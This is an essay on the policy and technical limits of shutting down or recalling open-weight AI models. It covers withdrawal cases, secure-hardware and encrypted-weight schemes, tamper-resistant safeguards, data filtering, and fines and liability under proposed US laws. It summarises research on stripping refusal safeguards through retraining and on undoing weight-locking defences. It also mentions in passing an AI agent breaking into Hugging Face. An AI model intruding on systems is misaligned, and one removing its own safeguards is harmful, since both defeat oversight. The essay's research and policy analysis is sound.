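In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later, saying they had accidentally skipped a test for toxic output that the company required before release. They removed the weights from Hugging Face, but other people had already saved them and uploaded them again, which the model's permissive licence allowed. Hosting companies then sold access to the larger version. Microsoft lost control of the model within about a day, even though it had a good reason to withdraw it and nobody seriously disputed its right to do so.

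Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images, was available for much longer. Runway published it on Hugging Face in October 2022 and deleted it 22 months later, in late August 2024, without a public explanation. Researchers at Stanford had found images of child sexual abuse in the dataset used to train the model, and in December 2023 they recommended that sites stop distributing versions without added safeguards where feasible. By the time Runway deleted the model, many programs and derivatives depended on it. Software that fetched it from Runway's page stopped working until users pointed it to another copy. Volunteers posted a copy on Hugging Face under a different account, and the derivatives remained on other sites.

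Microsoft had a similar experience in 2025 with VibeVoice, which turns text into realistic speech. It published the model in late August and removed the code on 5 September, saying that people had used the model in ways it was not intended for. The weights for the larger version also disappeared from Microsoft's page. Users had copied the code and these weights within those two weeks and kept the copies available under other accounts.

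Google chose a narrower response in autumn 2025, when Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that its open-weight model Gemma had generated a false rape allegation against her. She told Google to shut the model down until it could control it. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try it, but kept it available to developers, and the weights stayed online. This probably dealt with much of the immediate problem, because the people most likely to mistake Gemma for a reliable source of facts were using the website. It would not have stopped anyone from deliberately generating false allegations.

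These cases may make withdrawal look less effective than it usually is, because people remember the withdrawn models whose copies keep circulating. If a developer deletes a model that nobody has saved, the model disappears and there is little to report. That could happen quite often, since 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the site's summer report. But a government is unlikely to need a shutdown order for most of those models, and would worry more about the ones that thousands of people want on the day they are released.

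### How quickly a 2026 model spreads

The release of Kimi K3 shows how little time a government would have to stop a model from spreading. Nearly 3,700 developers were waiting to download the weights half an hour before Moonshot published them on 27 July, according to 李 (2026), in *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首*. The hosting companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks announced that they were ready to run the model on the first day, and Huawei had adapted it to its AI chips. An order to Moonshot that evening would not have covered these companies, which are in different countries and could already run the model.

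The file's size would not have slowed them down much. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts it at 1.56 terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, which many homes can get, the transfer takes:

1.56 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 12,480 seconds, or about three and a half hours

A data centre with a connection ten times as fast could download all of K3 in about 21 minutes. If an order took three days to arrive, as the June letter to Anthropic did, even someone with a fairly slow connection could have finished by then.

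Other leading models have reached hundreds of thousands of downloads within a month. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, lists 410,100 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released on 4 September, and 761,400 for GLM-5.3-Flash, released on 26 August. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads for all Chinese open models, according to *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) in the Communist Party newspaper 人民日报 (People's Daily).

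That is more downloads than there are people on Earth, so the figure is clearly not a count of users, and it isn't a count of complete copies either. *Models Download Stats* explains that Hugging Face usually counts requests for one small file, such as the configuration file that describes a model's structure. A request counts even if it asks only for information about that file. A program that checks for a new version whenever it starts could therefore add a "download" each time without copying the weights again. Hugging Face also doesn't remove repeated requests by the same user. A forum user reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that all-time counts sometimes fell from one day to the next.

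Download counts can also be too low. They leave out torrents, other hubs, and copies that people pass to colleagues on a disk, and a compressed version under another account is counted separately. Most downloads are of small models. In the figures that 腾讯科技 reports, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads where the size is known, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. A large total for a company or country is therefore a poor guide to how many people hold a copy of its most dangerous model.

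Downloads also don't measure how much people use a model. Tencent's Hy4 preview had 6,400 downloads in the Interconnects index but reached about 1.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to hosted models. GLM-5.3-Flash had about 120 times as many downloads but similar traffic, at 1.8 trillion tokens a day.

Derivatives give a better idea of how far a model has spread beyond its developer, because somebody has to make each one and upload it. Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, and over 170,000 of them derive from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Many are probably slight variations that hardly anyone uses, and companies keep others private, so we can't tell from this count how many are running. A complete recall would still take a lot of work. If an official spent five minutes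 on each Qwen derivative, checking what it was and contacting its owner, it would take about 14,000 hours, or seven years for one person working full-time.

Some of those owners would be American companies. Hugging Face found that most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. Some of the adaptations only changed the file format or adjusted the model for a particular chip. A government that wanted every copy of a Chinese model deleted would therefore have to start with companies in its own country, which it could find even if it couldn't find other owners.

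### What a withdrawal still achieves

A shutdown order to the developer would still have some useful effects, mainly on casual users, who rarely have a server with eight expensive processors. If Moonshot closed its website and paid service, many of its customers would have to find another supplier of K3, and some would switch to a different model instead. Someone who was misusing K3 on impulse might give up.

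How much total use would fall depends on how the other hosts respond. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. People used these models through companies that could switch them off. If the larger hosts followed Moonshot's example, whether because of their contracts or to protect their reputations, K3 would become much harder to use without technical skill. If they tried to win Moonshot's customers instead, the order might do little more than move the business to them. An order addressed to the hosts would avoid this uncertainty.

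Removing the official file also makes a trustworthy copy harder to find. A newcomer would have to download K3 from a stranger, who might have altered the weights or hidden malicious software among the accompanying files. People can check for this by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one Moonshot published, if someone kept a record of it. Experienced users would manage this easily, so the removal would mostly discourage beginners.

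The surviving copies would also stop improving, at least through Moonshot's work. The company released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 5 November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports, just over three months after K3's. If an order had stopped that release, people with K3 would have had to improve it themselves or wait for another developer. Ordinary users would probably lose interest in K3 fairly soon because the field moves quickly, but the model would remain as capable as before. If it could find a certain kind of software vulnerability in July, it could still do so in December, and an attacker would only need a target that had not fixed the flaw.

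A withdrawal would also affect law-abiding users most. A bank or hospital would probably stop using K3 as soon as its lawyers heard about the order, even if the order did not strictly apply to it, while a criminal with a copy would have no reason to stop. This could matter during an attack. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions prevented them from analysing some of the malicious code. Hall reports that Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model. If a government had just ordered that model's developer to shut it down, Hugging Face could still have run a copy, but it would first have had to decide whether it was allowed to.

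## Can an off switch be built into the weights before release?

Moonshot could not have disabled the downloaded copies of Kimi K3, because it had published the weights as an ordinary file. Researchers have proposed several ways to release a model that its developer could still disable later. The more promising ones stop users from running the model independently, so a model released that way would no longer be open-weight.

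Other researchers try to leave dangerous abilities out of a model or make them hard to restore. This could reduce the need for shutdown orders, but it isn't an off switch, because it can't deal with a danger that nobody anticipated before release.

### Why an ordinary weights file has no switch

Because the weights are only data, whoever runs the model chooses the program that uses them. They can also disconnect the computer from the internet or set its clock to any date. A developer therefore can't rely on a stop command reaching the machine, or on the machine's clock to show that a licence has expired.

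A developer could release the model in a program that checks for a licence. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version that runs the model only if the user has a valid digital permission from the owner. Someone who has the whole program can remove such a check, or an expiry date, and keep the model.

They also describe a more ambitious design, which mixes the check into the model's own calculations so that the answers are poor without permission. The user would need a new permission for every request, and the owner could obey a shutdown order by no longer issuing them. Disguising the check takes almost no extra computing power, but nobody can prove that a skilled user won't find it. Cheng and colleagues prove that no such scheme is perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited permissions, because the answers eventually reveal enough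 to reconstruct the model. An owner could limit the number of answers, but many businesses would not accept a limit.

Another approach is to lock the file. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes changing a small number of weights so that the model is useless until the user restores the correct values with a key. *CryptoTensors* (2025) presents a file format that encrypts each block of weights separately, for distributing models that the developer wants to keep closed. These methods help against a thief who has the file but no key, but much less against a customer who has already unlocked the model on a computer he controls. He may be able to save the unlocked weights, and a shutdown order cannot recover them.

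### Encrypted weights and secure chips

Secure hardware is meant to solve this problem by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of a chip, which even the computer's owner can't read. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using such hardware to license weights to a single device, so that the user can't move them to another.

If Moonshot had released K3 this way, with keys that lasted 24 hours, it could have obeyed a shutdown order by refusing to renew them, and every copy would have stopped within a day. The chips would need clocks that their owners couldn't reset, and would have to stop running K3 when they couldn't reach Moonshot's server to renew a key. Otherwise an owner could keep the model running by unplugging the network cable. But then a network failure, or Moonshot's bankruptcy, would also stop K3 in the hospitals and factories that used it.

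Secure hardware is probably more feasible for large models than Cheng and colleagues thought. They doubted that large models could use it because they believed suitable graphics processors were not yet on sale. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) lists Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors as having a protected area, and eight H100s can run the smallest compressed version of K3. The protection would still have to cover all eight processors and the data passing between them.

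More seriously, the scheme has to work against every holder. If one holder among thousands extracts the decrypted weights, he can publish them as an ordinary file that anyone can run without a key. The developer must therefore trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that no holder, including a foreign intelligence service, can defeat the chip.

Clifford and colleagues also tested lower-overhead locks that use a chip's own characteristics. Some make the model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware. Others scramble the weights using a measurement of the authorised chip, such as how many clock cycles it takes to add numbers repeatedly. That cycle count has only about a million possible values, and some different processors share the same one. Clifford and colleagues say none of their locks provides security by itself. The locks also assume that an attacker has the weights but not the authorised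 chip, but a customer who ignores a shutdown order has both.

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust a chip. The user's computer calculates with encrypted weights and produces an encrypted answer, which only the developer can decrypt. The developer could obey a shutdown order by refusing to decrypt any more answers. But Cheng and colleagues estimate that computing on encrypted weights often takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation, so an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between about three hours and twelve days. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a frontier model has.

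A developer could instead publish most of the model and keep the rest on its own server. The two parts would have to exchange data for every token, which would slow the model down, and users might be able to reconstruct the missing part. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily do this when the private part is small, and that nobody yet knows how much harder it is with large models. Other schemes publish the weights in an altered form that is supposed to protect them. In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025), Yang, Tang and colleagues found that a prominent scheme did not protect them.

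Casper and colleagues do not consider split models, hardware locks or homomorphic encryption to be open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. They suggest using these methods as a temporary stage in which a developer could watch for problems before publishing the weights. Delaying publication has a similar effect. Moonshot announced K3 eleven days before it published the weights, and an order during that time could have kept them private.

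One of Cheng and colleagues' proposals does leave the weights open, but it identifies copies rather than stopping them. The developer trains the model to give secret answers to secret questions. If a company claimed after a shutdown order to be running a different model, an inspector could ask that model the questions. Cheng and colleagues trained roughly 1,000 such questions into a model with about seven billion weights, with little loss of accuracy, and at least half of the answers typically survived ordinary retraining. This would help inspectors prove where a derivative came from when they can see only its answers. It wouldn't help with a copy on a private machine, because the inspector couldn't question it.

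### Safeguards that resist retraining

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they publish it. Users can remove this safeguard with further training, and Casper and colleagues report that people have made thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make such retraining slow, expensive or damaging to the model, even when its weights are public.

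Most early attempts added the protection after the main training. Some researchers reported that their models withstood further training on thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues report that in other teams' tests, even the best methods lasted only several hundred steps, each step being one adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for such defences, also found current ones largely unsuccessful.

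In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) introduced SpecDef, a method that rearranges a model's weights so that its answers hardly change but further training usually ruins the model. It worked on models with up to 20 billion weights, in tests where ten earlier defences failed. But they also proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo SpecDef, and a broad class of similar methods, using resources that grow only in proportion to the size of the model.

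SpecDef also blocks harmless training. A hospital trying to adapt the model to its own records would face the same obstacle as a criminal, but would be less likely to look for a way around it. The method may be most useful against accidents, such as a company weakening a model's safeguards while training it for an unrelated task.

### Leaving an ability out from the start

Developers can filter text about a dangerous subject out of the data before training begins. It is harder to give a model knowledge it never had than to restore knowledge that was removed after training.

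For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch to test this. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. Another version used a small AI classifier to return some harmless documents to the later part of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

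Later studies used other subjects and methods. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical documents and also adjusted the model after every 50 training steps to make it worse at predicting medical text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) left proteins from viruses out of the training data for specialised biology models.

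| Study | Weights in largest model | Subject left out | Retraining resisted or needed to restore it | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | Resisted up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens | No loss observed on unrelated tasks |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times as much as after a leading method of removing knowledge later | Slightly worse at biology |
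| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as much as with filtering alone | Slightly worse in general, more so at biology |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | About $80 of computing | Little change on other proteins |

These results are much better than those for safeguards added later, but the amounts of retraining are still small. O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the model's original training data. Glarou and Jaggi's 2.1 million tokens are roughly fifteen to twenty books. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, if suitable text were already available.

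Obtaining the text for retraining could be harder than obtaining the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on material from a research project that had cost more than $200,000, including its tests, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. That would not stop a government laboratory that already had the expertise. The number of retraining steps needed also depends heavily on the test. A filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* was one of the ten defences that failed in Rosati and colleagues' comparison, where it lasted longer than most of the others but for far fewer than 10,000 steps.

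Rathi and Radford also report a "7000× compute slowdown", meaning that their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. This figure measures how little medicine the model had learned, not how much work it would take to restore that knowledge.

Filtering could work better on larger models. The advantage of Glarou and Jaggi's method over filtering alone grew from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in their largest. But even the *Deep Ignorance* models are very small by current standards. Each takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and K3's file is more than 100 times as large.

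A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' models answered questions about the filtered-out subject well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard made this less effective, but none of the defences held when someone both retrained the model and supplied the information. This weakness matters less when the information is easy to find, because the user could read it without the model.

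Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of scientific knowledge. It doesn't reliably prevent general behaviour such as producing abusive text, which a model can do without specialised facts. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering can separate the skills for attacking computers from those for defending them. The June order against Anthropic concerned this kind of ability. A model that knew too little to find software vulnerabilities would also be less useful to people trying to fix them.

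Before training starts, a developer must also choose what to remove. If it discovers a dangerous ability afterwards, it may have to train the model again from scratch, which could cost more than $100 million for a model covered by the AI Kill Switch Act. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the federal government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set performance and safety standards. The experiments suggest that such standards should give more credit for leaving dangerous abilities out of a model than for teaching it to refuse.

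A developer that can't remove an ability can still test before release how dangerous the model could become. OpenAI did this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b by retraining it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the retrained model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk, and at least one existing open model came close to matching it on most of the biology tests. OpenAI therefore had good reason to think that publishing the weights would add little danger in biology. But the test used the training methods of 2025, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model if someone finds a better one.

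## Do penalties on developers work once the weights are out?

A government can still fine a developer that cannot recall its model. The fine would not bring back the copies, but it might persuade the next developer to be more careful, or not to publish at all.

### What a daily fine is for

The AI Kill Switch Act, in the text from the Office of Rep. Lieu, would allow fines on a covered entity of up to $2 million a day for an ordinary breach, such as reporting an incident late, and up to $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. The higher maximum also applies to the duties that come with an order, such as preserving the weights and confirming compliance. Minor or technical violations don't count if the entity corrects them within 30 days of discovery.

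The department would have to give notice and offer a hearing before fining anyone. In setting the amount, it would consider the violation's seriousness and length, the company's degree of fault, any earlier violations, any good-faith efforts to comply, whether the company self-reported, and anything else that justice requires.

A company that defied an order for 30 days could be fined up to $600 million, at $20 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum daily fine is nearly 15 times its daily revenue. Such a company would lose far less by obeying. The fine puts less pressure on the largest companies. One that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would take in more each day than the maximum fine, so the department might also need a court order to make it stop.

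In *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court explained when daily fines make sense. A baking company had agreed with the Federal Trade Commission not to buy other bakeries, but bought some anyway. The Court had to decide whether each purchase was a single violation, with a maximum fine of $5,000, or a new violation every day the company kept what it had bought.

The judges chose daily fines. They found that the violations Congress had in mind, such as leaving up a billboard with a false advertisement, shared two features: the harm to the public and the violator's advantage both grew over time, and the violator could end the effects. Without those features, they wrote, daily fines would probably deter no better than a single fine, and letting them accumulate would be "unfair". The case concerned the commission's own statutes, so it wouldn't stop Congress from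 writing a harsher law for AI. But it helps show why a fine that suits a hosted model can be a poor fit for a published one.

The baking company could stop its fine from growing by selling the bakeries, and the provider of a hosted model can do so by closing its service. Suppose the department orders Moonshot to end all use of Kimi K3, and Moonshot closes its own service the same day. If the department counts the surviving copies as continued defiance, the maximum fine reaches $600 million after a month and $7.3 billion after a year, whatever Moonshot does. If the department accepts that Moonshot has done all it can, the fine stops growing, but the same copies remain in either case.

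The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994) similarly distinguishes two kinds of fines that judges impose. A daily fine for disobeying an order puts "constant coercive pressure" on a person until they obey, whereas a penalty for a completed act can only punish. A fine for uploading model weights would be the second kind, because the upload is already complete.

### Inability to comply as a defence

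US law on inability to comply is clearest for contempt of court, which means disobeying a judge's order. A company could face contempt because the AI Kill Switch Act lets the department refer a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to order the company to comply.

In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that present inability to comply with a court order is a defence to civil contempt, which aims to make someone obey. The person must produce evidence of that inability and can't use the contempt hearing to reargue the original order. A court had ordered Rylander, the president of two companies, to give their records to the tax authorities, and he claimed not to have them. He lost because he refused to answer questions about that claim. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defenses—Inability Versus Refusal to Comply* describes good-faith inability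 as a complete defence to criminal contempt too, where the aim is to punish.

Moonshot could easily give the court evidence that it cannot recall K3. Its licence has no clause for recalling copies, and there are versions of the model under other people's accounts. A prosecutor might answer that Moonshot caused its own inability by publishing the weights.

The Ninth Circuit's *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999) suggests how judges might treat that argument. A couple who had sold investments in a fraudulent scheme kept their commissions in a trust in the Cook Islands. When a court ordered them to bring the money back, the foreign trustee refused, as the trust's terms required, and the couple said they couldn't comply. The appeals court doubted that inability is a defence when someone has deliberately arranged it. It didn't have to decide that question, because it accepted the trial judge's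 finding that the couple still controlled the trust, from which they had earlier obtained more than $1 million to pay their taxes.

A developer usually publishes weights to attract users, before any order exists, and really does lose control of them. A court would probably treat it more leniently than the couple with the trust. A company that rushed to publish because it expected an order would have a much weaker defence.

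It is less clear that inability would excuse a company from an administrative fine, which a department can impose without a prior court order. The AI Kill Switch Act has no inability defence. The department could reduce the fine if the company had acted in good faith or was not to blame, but it would not have to. The bill sets no minimum, so the department could reduce the fine to zero.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long dealt with similar questions, and many of the laws it enforces allow fines without proof of fault. *A Framework for Statute-Specific Approaches to Penalty Assessments* (1984) tells EPA staff to consider how much control the violator had and whether it could have foreseen the problem. Staff can normally adjust the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation by up to 20%, and by more than 30% only in extraordinary circumstances. In some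 programmes, a violator that is entirely blameless may face no penalty. Staff may also reduce the fine when a violator took too long to fix a problem, but only if the cause of the delay was outside its control and not reasonably foreseeable.

Moonshot would have trouble meeting the last condition. It could show that the copies were outside its control, but it could hardly call them unforeseeable when thousands of developers were waiting for the file. If the department followed the EPA's approach and took 20% off a $600 million fine, Moonshot would still owe $480 million.

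Moonshot's best response would probably be to challenge an impossible order immediately, rather than wait for the fine. The bill sends such challenges to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. DEA* (1991), that court reviewed the criteria the Drug Enforcement Administration had used to decide whether marijuana had an accepted medical use. It found three of them unreasonable because no drug could meet them while under the strictest controls, and sent the decision back to the agency for an explanation. The case did not involve a fine, but the reasoning would help a developer ordered to shut down every copy of a published model.

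Moonshot could also argue that it stopped being a covered entity when it closed its service, because the definition applies to a company that "operates" the technology and makes it available. The department could answer that Moonshot was covered when it received the order. If Moonshot won this argument, the fine could only force it to close its own service.

### Developers abroad, anonymous uploaders and companies without money

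After a developer loses every appeal, the department still has to collect the fine. The bill has no procedure for collecting it abroad. Courts generally don't collect fines for foreign governments, so the department would have to look for the developer's property in the United States.

Moonshot may have assets that a US court could seize. American customers pay for its service, and if a large American host owed it money under an agreement to sell access to K3, a court might be able to seize that payment. But Moonshot could refuse to pay a fine and stop doing business in the United States. If it expected to earn $50 million there and had another $10 million in American bank accounts, refusing to pay a $600 million fine would cost it about $60 million, so the fine would have only a tenth of its intended effect.

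The couple in the Ninth Circuit case had put their money out of the court's reach, but they were still in the United States, so the judge could jail them. Moonshot's managers could avoid jail by staying out of the country. A developer with no American customers, property or staff could probably ignore the fine, although its government might come under diplomatic pressure.

A model that costs more than $100 million to train needs a large data centre and many employees, so somebody will almost certainly know who developed it. The person who uploads a copy may be much harder to identify, as with the 4chan user who posted Meta's LLaMA weights. Investigators could ask a website for account records, but a careful uploader might have left no useful ones. Even if investigators identified the uploader, the bill would not let the department fine someone who ran no service and earned nothing from the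 model. Penalising such a person would require a different law, such as one with criminal penalties for users.

After a leak, the department could more easily find the developer than the leaker. Fining the developer could make sense if it had protected the weights badly, because the threat of a fine would give other companies a reason to improve their security. If the developer had taken every reasonable precaution, a fine would do little except add to its losses. The bill's culpability factor would let the department distinguish between these cases.

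Even a known American can delay enforcement for a long time. Rylander avoided court officials for so long that 21 months passed between the tax authorities' first demand and the contempt order. That case involved only one man and two companies' records. A popular model can spread around the world in far less time.

A company with no money can't pay a fine, even if it cooperates. A start-up might spend its investors' money on training, publish the model and close before anything goes wrong. The EPA generally avoids fines that a violator clearly can't afford, but it reserves the option of putting a company out of business. The department could also fine a developer out of business, since the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't include ability to pay among the factors it lists. Bankrupting a developer would set an example for others, but the developer would pay only a small part of the fine and the model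 would remain available.

### When would a fine change the decision to publish?

Any effect of a fine on a published model has to come before publication, when the developer can still keep the weights private. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that publishing will lead to a $600 million fine. The expected cost is:

0.01 × $600 million = $6 million

If the developer cares only about its average profit, it will still publish when it expects to earn at least $6 million more by publishing than by keeping the weights private. If it expects to earn $20 million more, the chance of the fine would have to exceed 3.3% to change its decision. The table below shows how these results vary with the fine's duration and the amount the developer would actually pay.

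| Situation | Chance of paying | Amount paid | Expected cost of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for 30 days | 1% | $600 million | $6 million |
| Maximum fine for a year | 1% | $7.3 billion | $73 million |
| Company with only $30 million | 1% | $30 million | $300,000 |
| Foreign company that would give up $60 million of American business and property | 1% | $60 million | $600,000 |
| Certain fine of $2 million a day for a year | 100% | $730 million | $730 million |

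These figures leave out the directors' attitude to risk. A cautious board might reject a 1% chance of bankruptcy even if the average cost looked small. The founders of a struggling start-up might accept that risk, because they would lose the company anyway if the model failed to attract attention.

The first two rows also assume that the department would fine developers for copies they can't stop. If it fined them only for what they could control, any developer could avoid the fine by closing its own service when ordered, whether or not it had published its weights. The threat of a fine would then give developers no reason to keep their weights private. To discourage publication, the law would have to make a developer pay more because it had published, and the developer could no longer avoid that extra cost once the weights were out.

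Banning the release of model weights could make sense as a policy, but it should be a deliberate choice. The AI Kill Switch Act would accidentally create such a ban for companies the department could actually fine if its duty to maintain a shutdown capability extended to every copy of a published model. A covered company that published a model could then owe up to $730 million a year, more than the smallest covered company earns from its technology, even if no incident had occurred.

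The government might be able to act before publication. The Attorney General could sue when the department believed a violation was "about to occur", and under the same broad reading of the duty, a plan to upload the weights would qualify. Stopping publication would protect the public better than a fine afterwards. But the narrower reading is still more likely, and Congress should vote explicitly on any power to stop publication.

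This kind of fine would also discourage safe and dangerous releases almost equally. The developer of a harmless model and the developer of one that helps people make weapons would face the same maximum fine for losing control of their copies. If Congress wants developers to be more careful, rather than just publish less, it needs a penalty that depends on what they did before release.

### Liability at the moment of release

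The best argument for attaching liability to the release itself is that the developer has full control of the model until then. It can test the model, remove a dangerous ability, delay publication or offer only a hosted service, and the government deals with one party instead of thousands. The developer also has most of the relevant information. If it publishes anyway and something goes wrong, most of the damage will fall on other people.

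Suppose publishing a model would earn its developer $20 million but carry a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so the release does more harm than good if nobody else benefits from it. An expected fine of $6 million wouldn't stop the developer, but having to pay for all the damage would, as long as the developer could afford it. If it had only $200 million, its own expected loss would be just $2 million. To address this, the law could require insurance or a deposit before release, and an insurer would have good reason to examine the model carefully.

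A bill before the U.S. Senate would penalise release directly. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would require the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over the model's code, data and weights on request. Nobody outside the programme could deploy such a model, and the bill's definition of "deploy" includes open-source release. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day, with no revenue test and no maximum.

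The bill would not require the model to pass the tests. A developer could take part, receive an alarming report and still publish the weights legally. The programme would give officials some warning, though, and the report could make it harder for the developer to claim later that it did not know about the danger.

The daily fine also suits open weights better than a fine for failing to stop other people's copies, because a developer can always join the programme. One that published without joining could probably stop the fine by doing so. But the model would already be public. If the fine ended a week after publication, the developer might owe as little as $7 million, which isn't much compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

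Opponents of release liability can argue that it would discourage useful research. A threshold of 10^26 operations exempts most models that universities train themselves, but the Senate bill also treats anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced model as its developer. A laboratory that adapted a large open-weight model and shared the result for use in commerce could therefore have to join the programme or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill has no exemption for academic work and no list of factors that could reduce the fine. Congress could fix much of this by exempting modifications that add no dangerous ability, though someone would have to verify that they add none.

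A wider objection to full liability is that it can prevent some good releases as well as bad ones, because developers collect only part of the benefit of publishing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that companies hosting the same published model compete with one another, which pushes prices towards the cost of computing. If the model in the earlier example saved its users $100 million, publishing it would be worthwhile overall despite the $50 million in expected damage. But a developer that earned only $20 million and had to pay for all the damage would keep it private.

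Developers also object to paying for crimes that other people commit, and few people would hold a knife manufacturer responsible for a stabbing. That comparison weakens when a company publishes something unusually dangerous after skipping obvious tests, because it could have foreseen the misuse and prevented it more easily than anyone else. A court would still have to establish how much difference the release made. If criminals could have done the same thing with an already public model, the new one may have added little to the damage. Developers can test this beforehand, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss-120b with existing open models.

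Fining one party to influence another can also go wrong. A federal fuel programme once penalised companies for not using enough of a biofuel that other companies had failed to produce. According to McGuireWoods' *D.C. Circuit Concludes EPA Cannot Use RFS Authority to Drive Cellulosic Biofuels*, the judges described the message to producers as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers." They threw out the 2012 requirement because the EPA had not made a neutral attempt to forecast production accurately. Fining a developer for what strangers do with its model could be just as ineffective, unless the fine depends on something the developer could have done differently.

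A penalty for careless release avoids most of these problems. The developer would pay if it had skipped the tests that a competent company would run, or had ignored their results, but not if it had tested properly and the danger only emerged later. Some damage would go uncompensated, and regulators would have to keep the required tests up to date, but developers who tested properly could publish without risking bankruptcy. Some supporters of open weights already accept something similar. The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting American AI companies from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate on security, if they commit to publishing capable models on a regular schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before it was published.

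## How do California and the EU handle shutdown and recall of open-weight models?

California's legislature addressed copies held by other people in 2024, two years before Congress began to consider the AI Kill Switch Act. The final version of California's bill, SB 1047, required an off switch only for models under the developer's control. The European Union (EU) has a broader power in its AI Act, which lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, demand the recall of a general-purpose model whether or not its weights are public. However, the Act doesn't specify how a developer would recall a file.

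### How SB 1047's "full shutdown" narrowed

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024, would have required the developer of a very large model to build the capability for a "full shutdown" before training began. The bill's original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined this as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer and storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person".

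The bill did not make clear whether "a person" meant only the developer or anybody. The first reading limited the duty to machines the developer owned or rented, while the second required the developer to have a way to stop the model on every downloader's computer. The bill defined "person" to include any individual or company, which supported the broader reading, but no developer could have met that broader duty after publishing its weights.

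A developer could avoid the duty by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that the model would not come close to having a hazardous capability. Few developers could have been sure of that before training, especially since they had to account for changes others might make later.

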